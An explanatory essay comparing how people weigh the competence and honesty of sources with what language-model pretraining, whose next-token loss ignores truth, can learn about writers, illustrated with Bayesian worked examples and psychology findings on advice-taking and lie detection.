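# How people judge the sources they learn from, and what language models learn about sources by predicting text

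## What vigilance toward sources means, and what a language model is trained to do

Epistemic vigilance is a psychologists' term for the mental mechanisms by which people guard against misinformation from others. Much of it concerns sources, meaning whoever or whatever a claim comes from, such as a speaker, a writer, a newspaper or a website. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also get nearly all their information from people, because their training begins with predicting a huge body of text that people wrote. Psychology, philosophy and machine learning all bear on whether that training produces anything like a person's sense of whom to believe.

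Take a medical claim. Two web pages both contain the sentence "This blood-pressure drug can damage the liver." One page is a safety notice from a national health agency. The other belongs to a site that also blames bad weather on secret government machines. An adult who reads the notice will probably call a pharmacist. If she meets the sentence on the conspiracy site instead, she will more likely shrug or look for a second source, although the words are identical and she understands them equally well in both places. (She may be wrong to shrug. The site could have copied the notice.)

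Suppose a company trains a language model on text that includes both pages. At each point in a page, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. The procedure is the same for both pages, and it has no step at which one claim is accepted and the other doubted.

### Vigilance in people

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) begins with the benefits and drawbacks of listening to others. Other people know things that we do not, and in general they are mistaken no more often than we are, since each of us is one of the "other people" to everyone else. If competence, meaning how likely a source is to know the truth about the matter, were the only concern, even blind reliance on others would often be worthwhile. Whether it is worth checking competence depends on how much time and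 effort the checking takes and how well it works.

Honesty, meaning how likely a source is to say what it believes and not to mislead, is the harder problem because the interests of speaker and hearer seldom coincide exactly. The hearer wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants to produce some effect in the hearer and does best to say whatever will produce it, true or false. Yet people communicate all the time, often with others whose interests diverge from their own, so Sperber and colleagues conclude that people must calibrate their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. They infer this from evolutionary reasoning and did not measure it, and they offer it as a framework for research without arguing each part in detail.

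A reliable informant must be both competent and honest, and the same person can be reliable on one topic or occasion but not another. Their example is Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. The conspiracy site's owner lacks competence if he sincerely misreads medical papers, and his honesty is also in question if he sells a herbal rival to the drug.

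Vigilance differs from suspicion and is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues call it the opposite of blind trust and compare it with walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians pass within inches of strangers who could collide with them, by accident or on purpose. They monitor one another's paths, mostly without noticing that they do, and pay closer attention when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. This monitoring lets them be at ease with one another. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, defended a similar claim about speech against Kourken Michaelian's criticisms, arguing that what people tell us is reliable largely because hearers are vigilant. If he is right, human writing owes some of its reliability to readers who would have noticed false claims, and a model trained on that writing benefits from their vigilance without checking anything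 itself.

The comparison with models depends on the difference between understanding a message and accepting it. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne to a dinner party. Andy, who thinks Joan is an underpaid junior academic, objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers, "Joan has money." Andy can understand that Barbara means Joan is well off, whether or not he believes her. Sperber and colleagues argue that a hearer interprets an utterance as though he were going to accept it, but this trust is tentative. The utterance also triggers vigilance, and the hearer accepts what he is told only if he finds no reason to doubt it.

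Some psychologists have put acceptance earlier. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues told participants they would be learning Hopi words and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the signal TRUE or FALSE. When participants were distracted during the signal FALSE, they later tended to remember the sentence as true, which suggested that people believe first and reject afterwards. Sperber and colleagues object that learning that a Monishna is not a star has no consequences for anyone, so nobody bothers to be vigilant about it. They cite a similar experiment by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), which used statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. The objection is a good one, but it matters less for the comparison with models, because even on Gilbert's view people can reject a claim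 at a later step.

### Prediction in models

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (2023) uses the example "the capital of Germany is", after which a model might learn to give "Berlin" the highest probability. The target is the token that actually comes next in the training text.

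The loss is the number that measures how badly the prediction went, and training tries to make it small. Lecture notes from MIT write it, for a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, as

loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

averaged over the training texts. In words: take the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, take the negative logarithm, and add up the results. Suppose that after "This blood-pressure drug can damage the" a model gives "kidneys" a probability of 0.30 and "liver" 0.20. The target is "liver", so the loss at this position is −ln 0.20, about 1.61. Had the model given "liver" 0.90, the loss would have been about 0.11, and at 0.01 it would have been 4.61.

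The algorithm then calculates which direction of change in each of the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour, often billions of them) would lower the loss, and moves each parameter a small step in that direction. The arithmetic is simplest at the model's last stage, where a function called softmax turns the tokens' raw scores into probabilities. If the model gave a token probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1 if the token is the target and p otherwise. In the example, the slope is −0.80 for "liver" and 0.30 for "kidneys", so the update pushes the score for "liver" up and the score for "kidneys" down.

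These formulas contain only tokens and probabilities. They have no term for whether the sentence is true, who wrote it, or whether anyone should trust the writer. If the page had falsely named the kidneys, "kidneys" would have been the target and the same rule would have raised its score. A true sentence and a false one have equal loss if the model gives them equal probability. The MIT notes divide all statements into valid and erroneous ones, and mention that for any person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, but neither category appears in the loss. The training text is free of falsehoods only because the notes assume it is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) similarly describes real pretraining as having no "true/false" labels on statements and giving the model only positive examples of fluent language.

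When a claim clashes with what an adult already believes, she can reject the claim, revise her belief, or think less of the source. In pretraining, by contrast, the model gives clashing text a low probability, so the loss is high and training pushes the model harder toward that text. In the simplest version of the procedure, a single push on the target's score is 0.99 when the model gave the target a probability of 0.01, and 0.10 when it gave 0.90. Real training averages over many passages at once, and a strange claim that occurs only once may leave little trace.

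The model can still learn something about the source. If a page opens with the agency's name, that name is among the earlier tokens in the formula, and the model can learn that "liver" is likelier after one heading than after another. Usually the evidence is less direct. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) treats a writer's beliefs as a hidden variable, because the training data contains texts by people with many different beliefs but no record of who believed what. The model can at most infer things about the writer from the text, somewhat as a Bayesian listener infers a speaker's reliability from what the speaker says.

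In practice, training does not treat all text alike. Developers filter the training text, which keeps out some conspiracy sites. After pretraining, they fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often with the same loss. They also use human ratings, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that a rating can reward an output for qualities other than matching the next token, and truth could be one of them. But the ratings actually reward what raters approve of, and Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, notes that a system can track approval accurately while its assertions get worse. *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, suggests that when a model answers without written reasoning, it draws on pretraining documents that resemble the sources that led to truthful answers in fine-tuning. If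 so, the model must already have learned something in pretraining about the differences between kinds of source.

Some people dispute that pretraining is comparable to learning from other people. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Dwarkesh Patel likens pretraining to the way people acquire the knowledge of earlier generations, though he grants that nobody does this by predicting tokens. But a person can refuse to believe testimony, so Reynolds gives a text-only system a different role from a hearer's, even though the system inherits patterns from what people have told one another. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further in his interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, saying that a language model has no ground truth against which its output could be right or wrong.

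### Three abilities

A training rule with no term for trust might still produce a model that handles sources well. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the evidence concerns three different abilities.

Source modelling is predicting different text for different kinds of writer. If a model with this ability is given the opening lines of the conspiracy site's page, it continues with the sort of thing the site would publish.

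Source-dependent learning means learning claims more strongly from some sources than from others during training. A model that learned this way from the agency's warning about one drug and the site's warning about another would later be more likely to tell a user that the first drug is dangerous, even with neither page in its context.

Source weighting in the prompt means giving a claim in the prompt more or less credence depending on who makes it. The prompt is the text a user gives to a trained model. A model that does this would answer "yes" more confidently if the user pasted in the sentence about the liver under the agency's name than under the site's.

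*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gives a clean example of source modelling on its own, in a language model trained on an invented encyclopedia. The encyclopedia has three types of author: one believes one set of propositions, another believes a second set, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author. The model's internal representation of an article's fifth token was enough to identify the author's type with 98% accuracy on articles held out from training. But the text the model generated did not express one coherent view of the toy world from one sample to the next. Information about the author's type helped predict the next word, and predicting well didn't require judging which author was right.

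Skill at judging sources in the prompt does not reliably carry over between tasks either. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested six models from four families in three professional domains, over more than a million trials. In one set-up, four sources in a group thread disagree, and the dissenting claim rests on an impossibly narrow confidence interval (the range within which the true value probably lies). The models reliably detected fabricated statistics of this kind in isolation, but treated them as valid when combining several sources. Some even flagged the fabrication in their written reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. The test varied the quality of a source's evidence more than its name, so it covers only part of source weighting in the prompt. Still, if competence fails to carry over between two tasks this similar, there is little reason to assume that it carries over from the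 prompt to training.

Source-dependent learning happens during training, when text from some sources changes a model's parameters more than text from others, while source weighting in the prompt happens after training, when the parameters are fixed. A model might rank the agency above the site in a prompt merely because its training text often describes health agencies as trustworthy. That would be knowledge about sources, but it wouldn't show whether the agency's own pages had changed the parameters more than the site's pages had.

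It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and conclude that a model is sensitive to sources when it may not be. A model could learn the agency's claims more strongly than the site's only because hospitals, newspapers and encyclopedias repeat what the agency says. A test of source-dependent learning therefore has to keep the number of repetitions equal and vary only who makes the claim. Ordinary web text almost never meets these conditions, so researchers who want to run the test usually have to invent the text.

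## What theory says a listener and a text predictor should learn about sources

Anyone who invents training text to test a model needs to know what a perfect learner would infer from it. Philosophers and psychologists have worked this out in some detail for a listener, using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Much of the arithmetic is the same for a text predictor, but the result means something different, and prediction alone doesn't determine one fact about sources.

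### A listener who follows Bayes' rule

Take a question with two possible answers, yes and no. Before anyone speaks, the listener's credence (her degree of belief) that the answer is yes is p. The speaker gives the true answer with probability α, whichever answer that is. If the speaker says yes, the listener's new credence should be

p′ = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − α)).

The top of the fraction is the probability that the answer is yes and the speaker says yes. The bottom is that probability plus the probability that the answer is no and the speaker says yes.

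The probability α that a speaker gives the true answer depends on his competence and honesty. Let c be the probability that he believes the true answer, and h the probability that he says what he believes. He can give the true answer either by believing it and saying so, or by believing the false one and misreporting his belief, so α = ch + (1 − c)(1 − h). If c and h are both 0.9, α is 0.82. If this speaker claims that a drug damages the liver, a listener who had put the chance of that at 20% should raise it to about 53%.

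The formula also explains why a speaker who is reliably wrong is worth listening to. If a listener starts at even odds, a "yes" from a speaker with α = 0.9 raises her credence in "yes" to 0.9. A "yes" from a speaker with α = 0.1 lowers it to 0.1, so she is just as confident in "no". A speaker with α = 0.5 says "yes" equally often whether the answer is yes or no, so the listener's credence doesn't change. Ignorance alone is enough to make a speaker uninformative. If c is 0.5, α is 0.5 however honest the speaker is, because a liar who doesn't know the answer can't reliably give the wrong one.

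In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) describe an experiment by Olivier Mascaro and Dan Sperber in which an informant looked under two cups, one of which hid a candy. A puppet warned the child that the informant was a "big liar". When the informant then pointed to a cup, four-year-olds tended to choose the other one. With four cups, the lie would have been less informative, because ruling out one would have left three.

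The puppet had told the children whom they were dealing with. Usually a listener has to work out how reliable a speaker is from the same reports that she is using to learn about the world. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models of how she might do it. In the first, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, who says yes with a fixed probability a regardless of the facts. If r is the listener's credence that the source is reliable, a "yes" changes both of her credences:

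p′ = p(r + (1 − r)a) / [p(r + (1 − r)a) + (1 − p)(1 − r)a]

r′ = pr / [pr + (1 − r)a]

Suppose her credence that the drug damages the liver is p = 0.10, her trust in the source is 0.80, and she sets a at 0.5. After the report, her credence in the claim rises to 0.50 and her trust in the source falls to 0.44. A report of a surprising claim is therefore some evidence that the claim is true, but also some evidence that the source is unreliable. In this model, trust falls when p is below a and rises when p is above a. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found that people at first lower their estimate of a source that reports something unlikely.

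Erik Olsson's model, unlike Bovens and Hartmann's, allows for sources that lie. The listener spreads her credence over all values of α from 0 to 1 and uses the mean in the first formula above. She can learn to believe the opposite of what a liar says, but she can also mistake an honest speaker for a liar. Suppose she again starts with 10% credence in a claim, and thinks it 60% likely that the source is right nine times in ten and 40% likely that it is wrong nine times in ten. When the source affirms the claim, her credence in it rises to 13%. But because she doubted the claim, the report also raises her credence that the source is usually wrong from 40% to 75%. When the source affirms the claim in a second, independent report, her credence in the claim drops to 6%, below the 10% she started with.

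Merdes and colleagues find it problematic that a listener's prior beliefs can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. In the second step of my figures, part of the problem comes from a shortcut. Olsson's listener updates after each report and treats the next as unrelated, although the first report has linked her view of the claim to her view of the source. If she combined both reports in one calculation, she would end at 14%, but she would have to remember every past report to do that. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the basic difficulty of learning whom to trust when one can check people only against one's own uncertain beliefs.

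Shafto and colleagues model a child who hears an informant name an object. The informant is either knowledgeable or ignorant, and either helpful or out to mislead. A knowledgeable informant believes the right name, while an ignorant one believes a name picked at random. A helpful informant tends to choose the name that will lead the child to share his belief, and an unhelpful one tends to avoid it. From the name, the child jointly infers what the object is called, whether the informant knows, and whether he is trying to help. Distinguishing ignorance from deception affects how the child should treat the informant's next claim, because ignorance is a reason to ignore it and deception is a reason to suspect the opposite. The model fitted four-year-olds' choices best when it started with a moderate bias of 0.6 toward thinking people knowledgeable and the same bias toward thinking them helpful.

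Why would a speaker mislead? Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, put motives into the calculation. In the fuller version, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), a speaker who recommends an action weighs the listener's reward, R_L, against his own, R_S:

R_joint = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the speaker's benevolence, and he is more likely to recommend an action when its joint reward is higher. A stranger who earns $1,000 whenever somebody signs up for a certain credit card will probably recommend it whether or not it is any good, so his advice carries almost no information. A friend with λ near 1 would be less likely to recommend a bad card, so the same bonus should worry the listener less. If the speaker and listener share the pay-off, the incentive makes the advice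 more credible. In two experiments, American adults' judgments followed these predictions closely.

### A predictor that matches the text

Now give the listener and an ideal text predictor the same writers. All questions are yes/no, and before reading anything the listener thinks both answers equally likely. Of the writers, 70% give the true answer 95% of the time, and the other 30% give it only 40% of the time. Formal style appears in 80% of the first group's texts and 20% of the second's. The set-up is a small version of a proposal by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, that truthful writers share features such as a formal style by which a model can group them into a persona. (A later section takes up their experiments.)

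The fraction of all texts that are formal and come from the first group is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the fraction that are formal and come from the second is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. So a formal text comes from the first group with probability 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90. Its answer is true with probability 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40, which is also about 0.90. By the same steps, an informal text comes from the first group with probability 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37, and its answer is true with probability of about 0.60.

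| | Style unknown | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the writer is in the first group | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Chance that the answer is true | 0.785 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The bottom row gives the listener's credence in what she reads. If an informal page says yes, her credence in yes should be 0.60. If an independent formal page then says no, her credence should drop to about 0.15.

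Suppose the predictor is partway through an informal page where a question has just been asked, and it must assign a probability to each possible next word. The true answer is yes, and the predictor has learned from earlier text on this question how often each group says yes. It should give "yes" a probability of 0.60. This is the same as the listener's number, but here it is the share of such pages that will continue with "yes". The predictor should give the other 0.40 to "no", the false answer.

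Lowering that 0.40 because the answer is false would make the predictor worse. With 0.60 on "yes", its average loss on informal pages is about 0.67. With 0.99 on "yes", the loss would be about 0.01 on the six pages in ten where the answer is "yes" and 4.6 on the other four, for an average of about 1.85. The loss is smallest when the probabilities equal the frequencies, so an ideal predictor gives falsehoods in informal text a probability equal to their frequency there.

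Style alone does not help the predictor with a question that no earlier text has covered. However formal the page is, the predictor can do no better than 0.5, because it cannot determine which answer a well-informed writer would give. The listener, by contrast, is given the page's answer and only has to decide how much to believe it.

Other clues on a page can be stronger than style. If an informal writer has given one true answer, the chance that he belongs to the first group rises from 0.37 to 0.58, and the predictor should expect his next answer to be true with probability 0.72. After a false answer, the chance that he belongs to the first group falls to 0.05, and the probability that his next answer is true is 0.43. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) builds a toy world on this principle, in which each example contains two statements that are either both true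 or both random. A model can lower its loss on the second statement by inferring from the first which kind of example it is in.

Predicting text well therefore involves much of what a listener would want to know about sources, but it doesn't involve judging whether the claim is true. A developer can add that step outside the model, as Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) did in *Under the Influence* with a Bayesian calculation of how far a model should trust an adviser.

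### Which group is the truthful one?

So far the example has labeled one answer true and the other false. The predictor hasn't needed these labels, and it couldn't have learned them by prediction, because the same answers fit either labeling. Suppose the first group says yes to a question 95% of the time and the second group says yes 40% of the time. If the correct answer is yes, the first group is more truthful. If it is no, the first group is right 5% of the time and the second 60%. If the labels are swapped on every question, the second group is more truthful throughout.

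The corpus is the same in both worlds. If g stands for the writer's group, the probability of a text with a given style and answer is

P(text) = Σ_g P(g) · P(style | g) · P(answer | g),

and none of the three factors mentions truth. Both worlds give every possible text the same probability. By Bayes' rule, then, the odds between them after reading are the odds before reading, and another billion pages would not shift them. A perfect predictor could describe both groups down to their punctuation and still have no grounds for saying which of them to believe. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) raises a similar question about meaning, asking what any system, however much text it observes, can infer from the form of language about what speakers intend.

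A human listener can resolve this ambiguity because she has seen part of the world for herself. She may also assume that what people say is more often true than not, which Merdes and colleagues consider reasonable because communication would otherwise not be worthwhile. That assumption would settle the example, since 78.5% of all answers are true in the first world and only 21.5% in the second. But it comes from thinking about why people talk to one another, and the learner must already hold it to work out from the text which group is which.

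### What could break the tie

Real text contains more information than the example, including agreement and disagreement between writers. Agreement is informative when a question has many wrong answers. If two biographers independently give someone's birthday, and each is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the 364 wrong dates at random, both will be right in 25% of cases and they will give the same wrong date in 0.07%. If they agree, they are almost certainly right. On a yes/no question, both figures are 25%, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

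The computer science field of truth discovery relies on this idea. Its methods take conflicting claims from many sources and estimate both which claims are true and which sources are reliable. According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), many of these methods assume that a source is equally likely to be right about every item and that sources do not copy from one another. But copying is widespread on the web, and a source like Joan is trustworthy on Japanese prints except when she is selling one. The methods can fail even on suitable data. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) compared twelve of them and found that none did significantly better than random guessing when many sources were unreliable and each item had few conflicting claims.

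Outside knowledge about which sources are reliable helps a great deal. *MedTruth* (2018), a method for medical data, starts from a few reference sources that it assumes are more reliable than the rest. In a test with 100 sources, it identified every truth when only 6 sources were reliable. But somebody had to choose the reference sources, and minimizing the prediction loss does not identify them.

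Regularity is another possible tie-breaker. One rule of addition gives the right sum for every pair of numbers, but a learner has to memorise a hundred random mistakes one by one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) explains this with minimum description length, the principle that the best model of some data minimises the combined length of the model and the data encoded with its help. If each problem appears with its right answer and a random wrong one, the wrong answers take far more bits to encode. If the wrong answers instead follow one consistent rule about as simple as the true one, the learner has "no basis to prefer either". The paper's own experiments, covered in a later section, supported only part of this reasoning.

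Many real falsehoods are consistent. An obsolete medical doctrine can be as orderly as its successor, and thousands of sites may repeat a conspiracy theory in the same form. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether true answers are simpler to model in real text. Regularity also favours the simpler rule, so it points to the truth only where the truth is simpler than the falsehood.

Text also contains records of observation, such as weather logs, match results and laboratory readings. Merdes and colleagues distinguish between judging a source by how well its reports fit one's current beliefs and judging it by outcomes, as people can with a pregnancy test, because time will show whether the test was right. A text predictor can do something like the second. If one writer's forecasts on Monday match Tuesday's weather log more often than another's, learning that pattern makes the log easier to predict.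 Joshi and colleagues mention fact-checking websites as another possible clue, because a model could use their verdicts to group true and untrue statements.

Such records make the swap much more awkward. To call the first writer the unreliable one, a person would also have to call the weather logs false, along with the news reports of flooding that agree with them. The swap still works, because logs and news reports are also text and relabelling them changes no probability. Ruling it out requires the modest assumption that instruments mostly work and that people mostly write down what they saw.

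Once a model has separated the groups, though, it needs little more information to tell which is which. If the only possibilities are the original labels and a complete swap, one question with a known answer is enough to decide between them. Fine-tuning on answers that people have checked could supply many such questions.

### Default trust and independent reasons

Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about whether a hearer needs an anchor of this kind, and Sperber and colleagues review the dispute. John Locke held that other people's opinions floating in our brains make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they happen to be true. Elizabeth Fricker and other modern philosophers take a similar view, known as reductionism about testimony. For a reductionist, a true belief from testimony is knowledge only if the hearer has other true beliefs, acquired through perception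 or inference, that justify accepting it.

Anti-reductionists think that trust in testimony needs no such support. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid thought that God had given people a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe others, and that they were entitled to rely on both. Modern defenders of this side include Tony Coady and Tyler Burge. Burge holds that a hearer may accept whatever someone presents as true if she understands it and has no stronger reasons against it.

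David Lewis and Donald Davidson held that a common language is possible only if people use it truthfully most of the time. If they are right, nobody can relabel the whole corpus and keep the words' meanings. A community that said "it is raining" only in dry weather would be using those words to mean that the weather is dry. I think this is the best reason for dismissing the wholesale swap. It does not help with the blood-pressure drug, since people can disagree completely about one drug and still share a language.

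Sperber and colleagues point out that the dispute mixes up when testimony gives knowledge with how people actually treat it. They reject the view that people trust by default in practice. Defenders of that view hold that people examine a claim critically only when circumstances call for it, but this doesn't explain how people recognise such circumstances if they are not already vigilant.

A pretrained model resembles Reid's trusting hearer in two ways. If it trains only on text, it has no perceptions to check a writer against, so it could never meet the reductionist's condition. (*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* notes that the most capable models no longer train on text alone.) Training also moves it toward every passage by the same rule. Unlike Reid's hearer, though, it does not believe what people tell it. A model that gives 0.60 to the true answer and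 0.40 to the false one has learned how often each kind of writer says each thing, without believing either writer. The loss formula also lacks the exception that Burge's principle makes for reasons to doubt.

In one respect an ideal predictor is closer to the reductionist, because it would have a detailed record of which kinds of writer say what, and when. A careful reductionist would want that sort of evidence before trusting anybody, but the predictor's record comes entirely from testimony.

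Reynolds holds that a text-only model has neither a hearer's role nor a speaker's responsibility, and predicts that training will preserve the broad statistical features of a practice more consistently than it preserves who said something, where it came from, or what counted against it. If so, real models will understand sources less well than an ideal predictor would, because they will less consistently retain the details a listener needs to weigh a claim.

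## How well adults judge competence and honesty

Adults judge other people's competence moderately well, but do little better than chance at judging honesty from a speaker's face and voice. They judge honesty much better when they know what the speaker stands to gain. Even when they judge a source correctly, they often remember the claim and forget who made it.

### Taking advice

Psychologists who study trust in other people's competence often ask for numbers, because a number shows how far a person has moved. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 undergraduates guess the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. The students then saw each question again, along with their own first guess and another student's guess, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average, so they had a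 reason to use the advice well. The measure of how much they used it is

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

A student who first guesses 1905, learns that the adviser said 1830 and settles on 1885 has moved 20 of the 75 years toward the adviser's answer. That is a weight of 0.27, which was also the average in the experiment.

The advice deserved more weight. The advisers came from the same population as the students they advised, and their guesses were off by 50 years on average, against 56 for the students. Yaniv worked out which weight would have brought each final answer closest to the truth, and the average was 0.44. The Suez example shows why. One guess was 36 years later than the canal's opening in 1869 and the other was 39 years earlier, so a student who split the difference would have been less than two years off. Yet 28 of the 30 students gave advice an average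 weight below one half.

The students lost little accuracy by giving advice too little weight. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they considered the advice, and adding 0.17 to the weight of every piece would have reduced it only a few per cent further. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all. The students also had some idea of how much they knew. Those whose first guesses were more accurate gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the rest gave it 0.33, although nobody had told them how accurate their guesses were.

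In Yaniv's second experiment, a computer picked advice that was near the student's first guess, far from it, or in between. The better-informed students gave near advice a weight of 0.33 and far advice only 0.17. A Bayesian listener does something similar when a surprising report lowers her trust in the source. The less-informed students showed no such pattern and gave far advice a weight of 0.49. Advice also helped them more, cutting their errors by 27%, compared with 6% for the better-informed students.

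In the third experiment, a computer invented advice by adding years to the student's own guess or subtracting them. Half of this advice pointed toward the true date and half pointed away. The students never saw the answers, but they still gave more weight to advice that pointed the right way. Yaniv's explanation is that they could retrieve more support for it from memory. So people can partly check a claim against things they only half remember, without knowing anything about the person who made it.

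Yaniv's students knew their advisers only by a letter, such as K. In the wider run of experiments with this design, which by now have had about 17,000 participants, the average weight is 0.39. It is 0.48 when the experimenter describes the adviser in a way that suggests good advice, for instance as an expert, and 0.32 when the description suggests poor advice. The last figure is hardly lower than the 0.37 that people give an adviser about whom they hear nothing special, so a poor reputation costs an adviser surprisingly little. What people believed about the adviser predicted the weight better than how accurate the advice really was. (A study in 24 countries, which a later section describes, compared a scientist's credibility with a spiritual guru's.)

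An adviser's track record influences people more when they can watch it build up. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly and revise it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

People discount advice that would help them, and Yaniv thinks this is because they know their own reasons but can't see the adviser's. He prefers this explanation to vanity, which wouldn't explain why the less-informed students listened more. If he is right, people without an opinion of their own should use advice better, and Yaniv et al. (2012) found that they do. People who already have an estimate also tend to give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two of them or eight, so they ignore most of what a larger group knows.

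Jaquiery (2021), in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, defends people who discount advice. They would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but outside the laboratory too much trust can do serious harm, and they may bring that caution with them. This explanation is plausible, and it would make a weight of 0.27 a poor guide to how people treat an adviser they have good reason to trust.

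People begin to track competence early in childhood. In experiments by Fabrice Clément and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds saw one puppet give right answers and another give strange ones, and they then tended to trust the reliable puppet over the other. When even the reliable puppet contradicted what they had seen themselves, they tended to believe what they had seen. Three-year-olds were less consistent. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, objects that the children already knew which puppet was unreliable, because the experimenters had told them and shown them. Rejecting a source with a known bad record is much easier than spotting a bad source without one, and people have direct evidence about a speaker's record in only a minority of their dealings.

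### Spotting lies

In a typical lie-detection experiment, adults watch video clips of strangers, about half of whom are lying, and judge whether each one is telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

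These figures show that a judge's opinion is very weak evidence of honesty. The judges believed 61% of the truths, but they also believed 53% of the lies. If half of all statements are lies and a judge believes a particular statement, the chance that it is true rises from 50% to about 54%.

Bond and DePaulo think people have some ability to detect lies. People beat chance by only a small margin, but judges' scores vary so little that, relative to this variation, the margin is slightly larger than most effects in social psychology. Judges also do better with lies they can hear than with lies they can only see. But because judges differ so little, there is little reason to expect that some are experts. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that in a later analysis by the same two researchers, the best individual scores, around 75%, were no higher than guessing would produce among so many people,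 and experienced judges had no advantage. The National Communication Association reports that police officers do no better than college students and that training people in nonverbal communication helps little.

People judge honesty badly partly because they look for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away. Of the 46 studies in a review that Michaelian cites, five found that liars looked away more, six found that truth-tellers did, and 35 found no relationship. Bond and DePaulo trace the stereotype to a double standard. People think of their own lies as small and practical but imagine other liars as tormented by guilt, so they watch for signs of torment that most liars do not show.

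The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the few points above chance differently, with an analogy to a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which everybody scores about 55. If scores barely vary between students, it is more likely that ten questions were so easy that everybody got them right and the other 90 so hard that everybody guessed than that each student knew a tenth of the material and guessed the rest. On this view, nearly everyone catches the few liars who give themselves away and guesses about the others.

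Levine's truth-default theory holds that people normally take what they hear to be honest without considering the alternative, and start to wonder only when something prompts them, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with other evidence. This works because most people are honest most of the time. Suppose that nine statements in ten are true, and that judges still recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies. They would be right about 60% of the time, while a person who believed everything would be right 90% of the time. But that person would also believe every lie, and a single lie may be enough to empty a bank account.

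Most of these experiments ask people to judge strangers from a clip alone. Some researchers expect people to do much better with their friends, but Michaelian argues that studies of people in close relationships do not support this. Outside the laboratory, people usually discover lies through a third party, a confession or physical evidence, and rarely from how the liar behaved.

Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013), in *Overlooking the Obvious*, tested whether judges would do better if they knew why a speaker might lie. They first made 32 students watch a clock for 15 minutes, which the students found dull. Each student then had to describe a favourite or least favourite school course and claim either to like it or to dislike it. The researchers offered to let the student leave at once for making one of these claims, while the other would mean another 15 minutes with the clock. For half of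 the students, the claim that let them leave was a lie. All 32 made that claim, so the incentive predicted every lie. Other students then judged recordings of the offer, the description, or both.

| What the judges saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| The speaker, without sound | 51% |
| The speaker, with sound | 58% |
| The offer only | 97% |
| The offer, and the speaker with sound | 99% |
| The offer, and the speaker without sound | 76% |

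The last row is the most surprising. Knowing about the offer was enough to judge correctly, but many judges who also watched a silent video of the speaker went by the speaker's manner and got it wrong. The experiment is artificial, because outside a laboratory no incentive predicts lying perfectly and hearers rarely see it so plainly. But the result agrees with Oktar and colleagues' finding that people adjust quite precisely for an adviser's pay-offs when an experimenter spells them out. People can reason well about honesty from motives, but they go wrong when they see the speaker's face instead, or as well.

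### Belief before doubt

Gilbert's experiment with Hopi words suggested that a distracted hearer tends to believe even a sentence labeled "false". In 1993, he and two colleagues asked participants to read crime reports in which red print marked the false statements, and then recommend a prison sentence. Some participants also had to search for digits on the screen as they read. They recommended about 11 years when the false statements made the crime look worse, and about 6 years when they made it look milder. For participants without the extra task, the false statements made little difference.

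The objection that nothing depended on the Hopi words is harder to make about a crime report, because whether a robber threatened his victim matters to his sentence. Myrto Pantazi and colleagues (2018) found that false statements in crime reports influenced judgment and memory even in people who weren't distracted.

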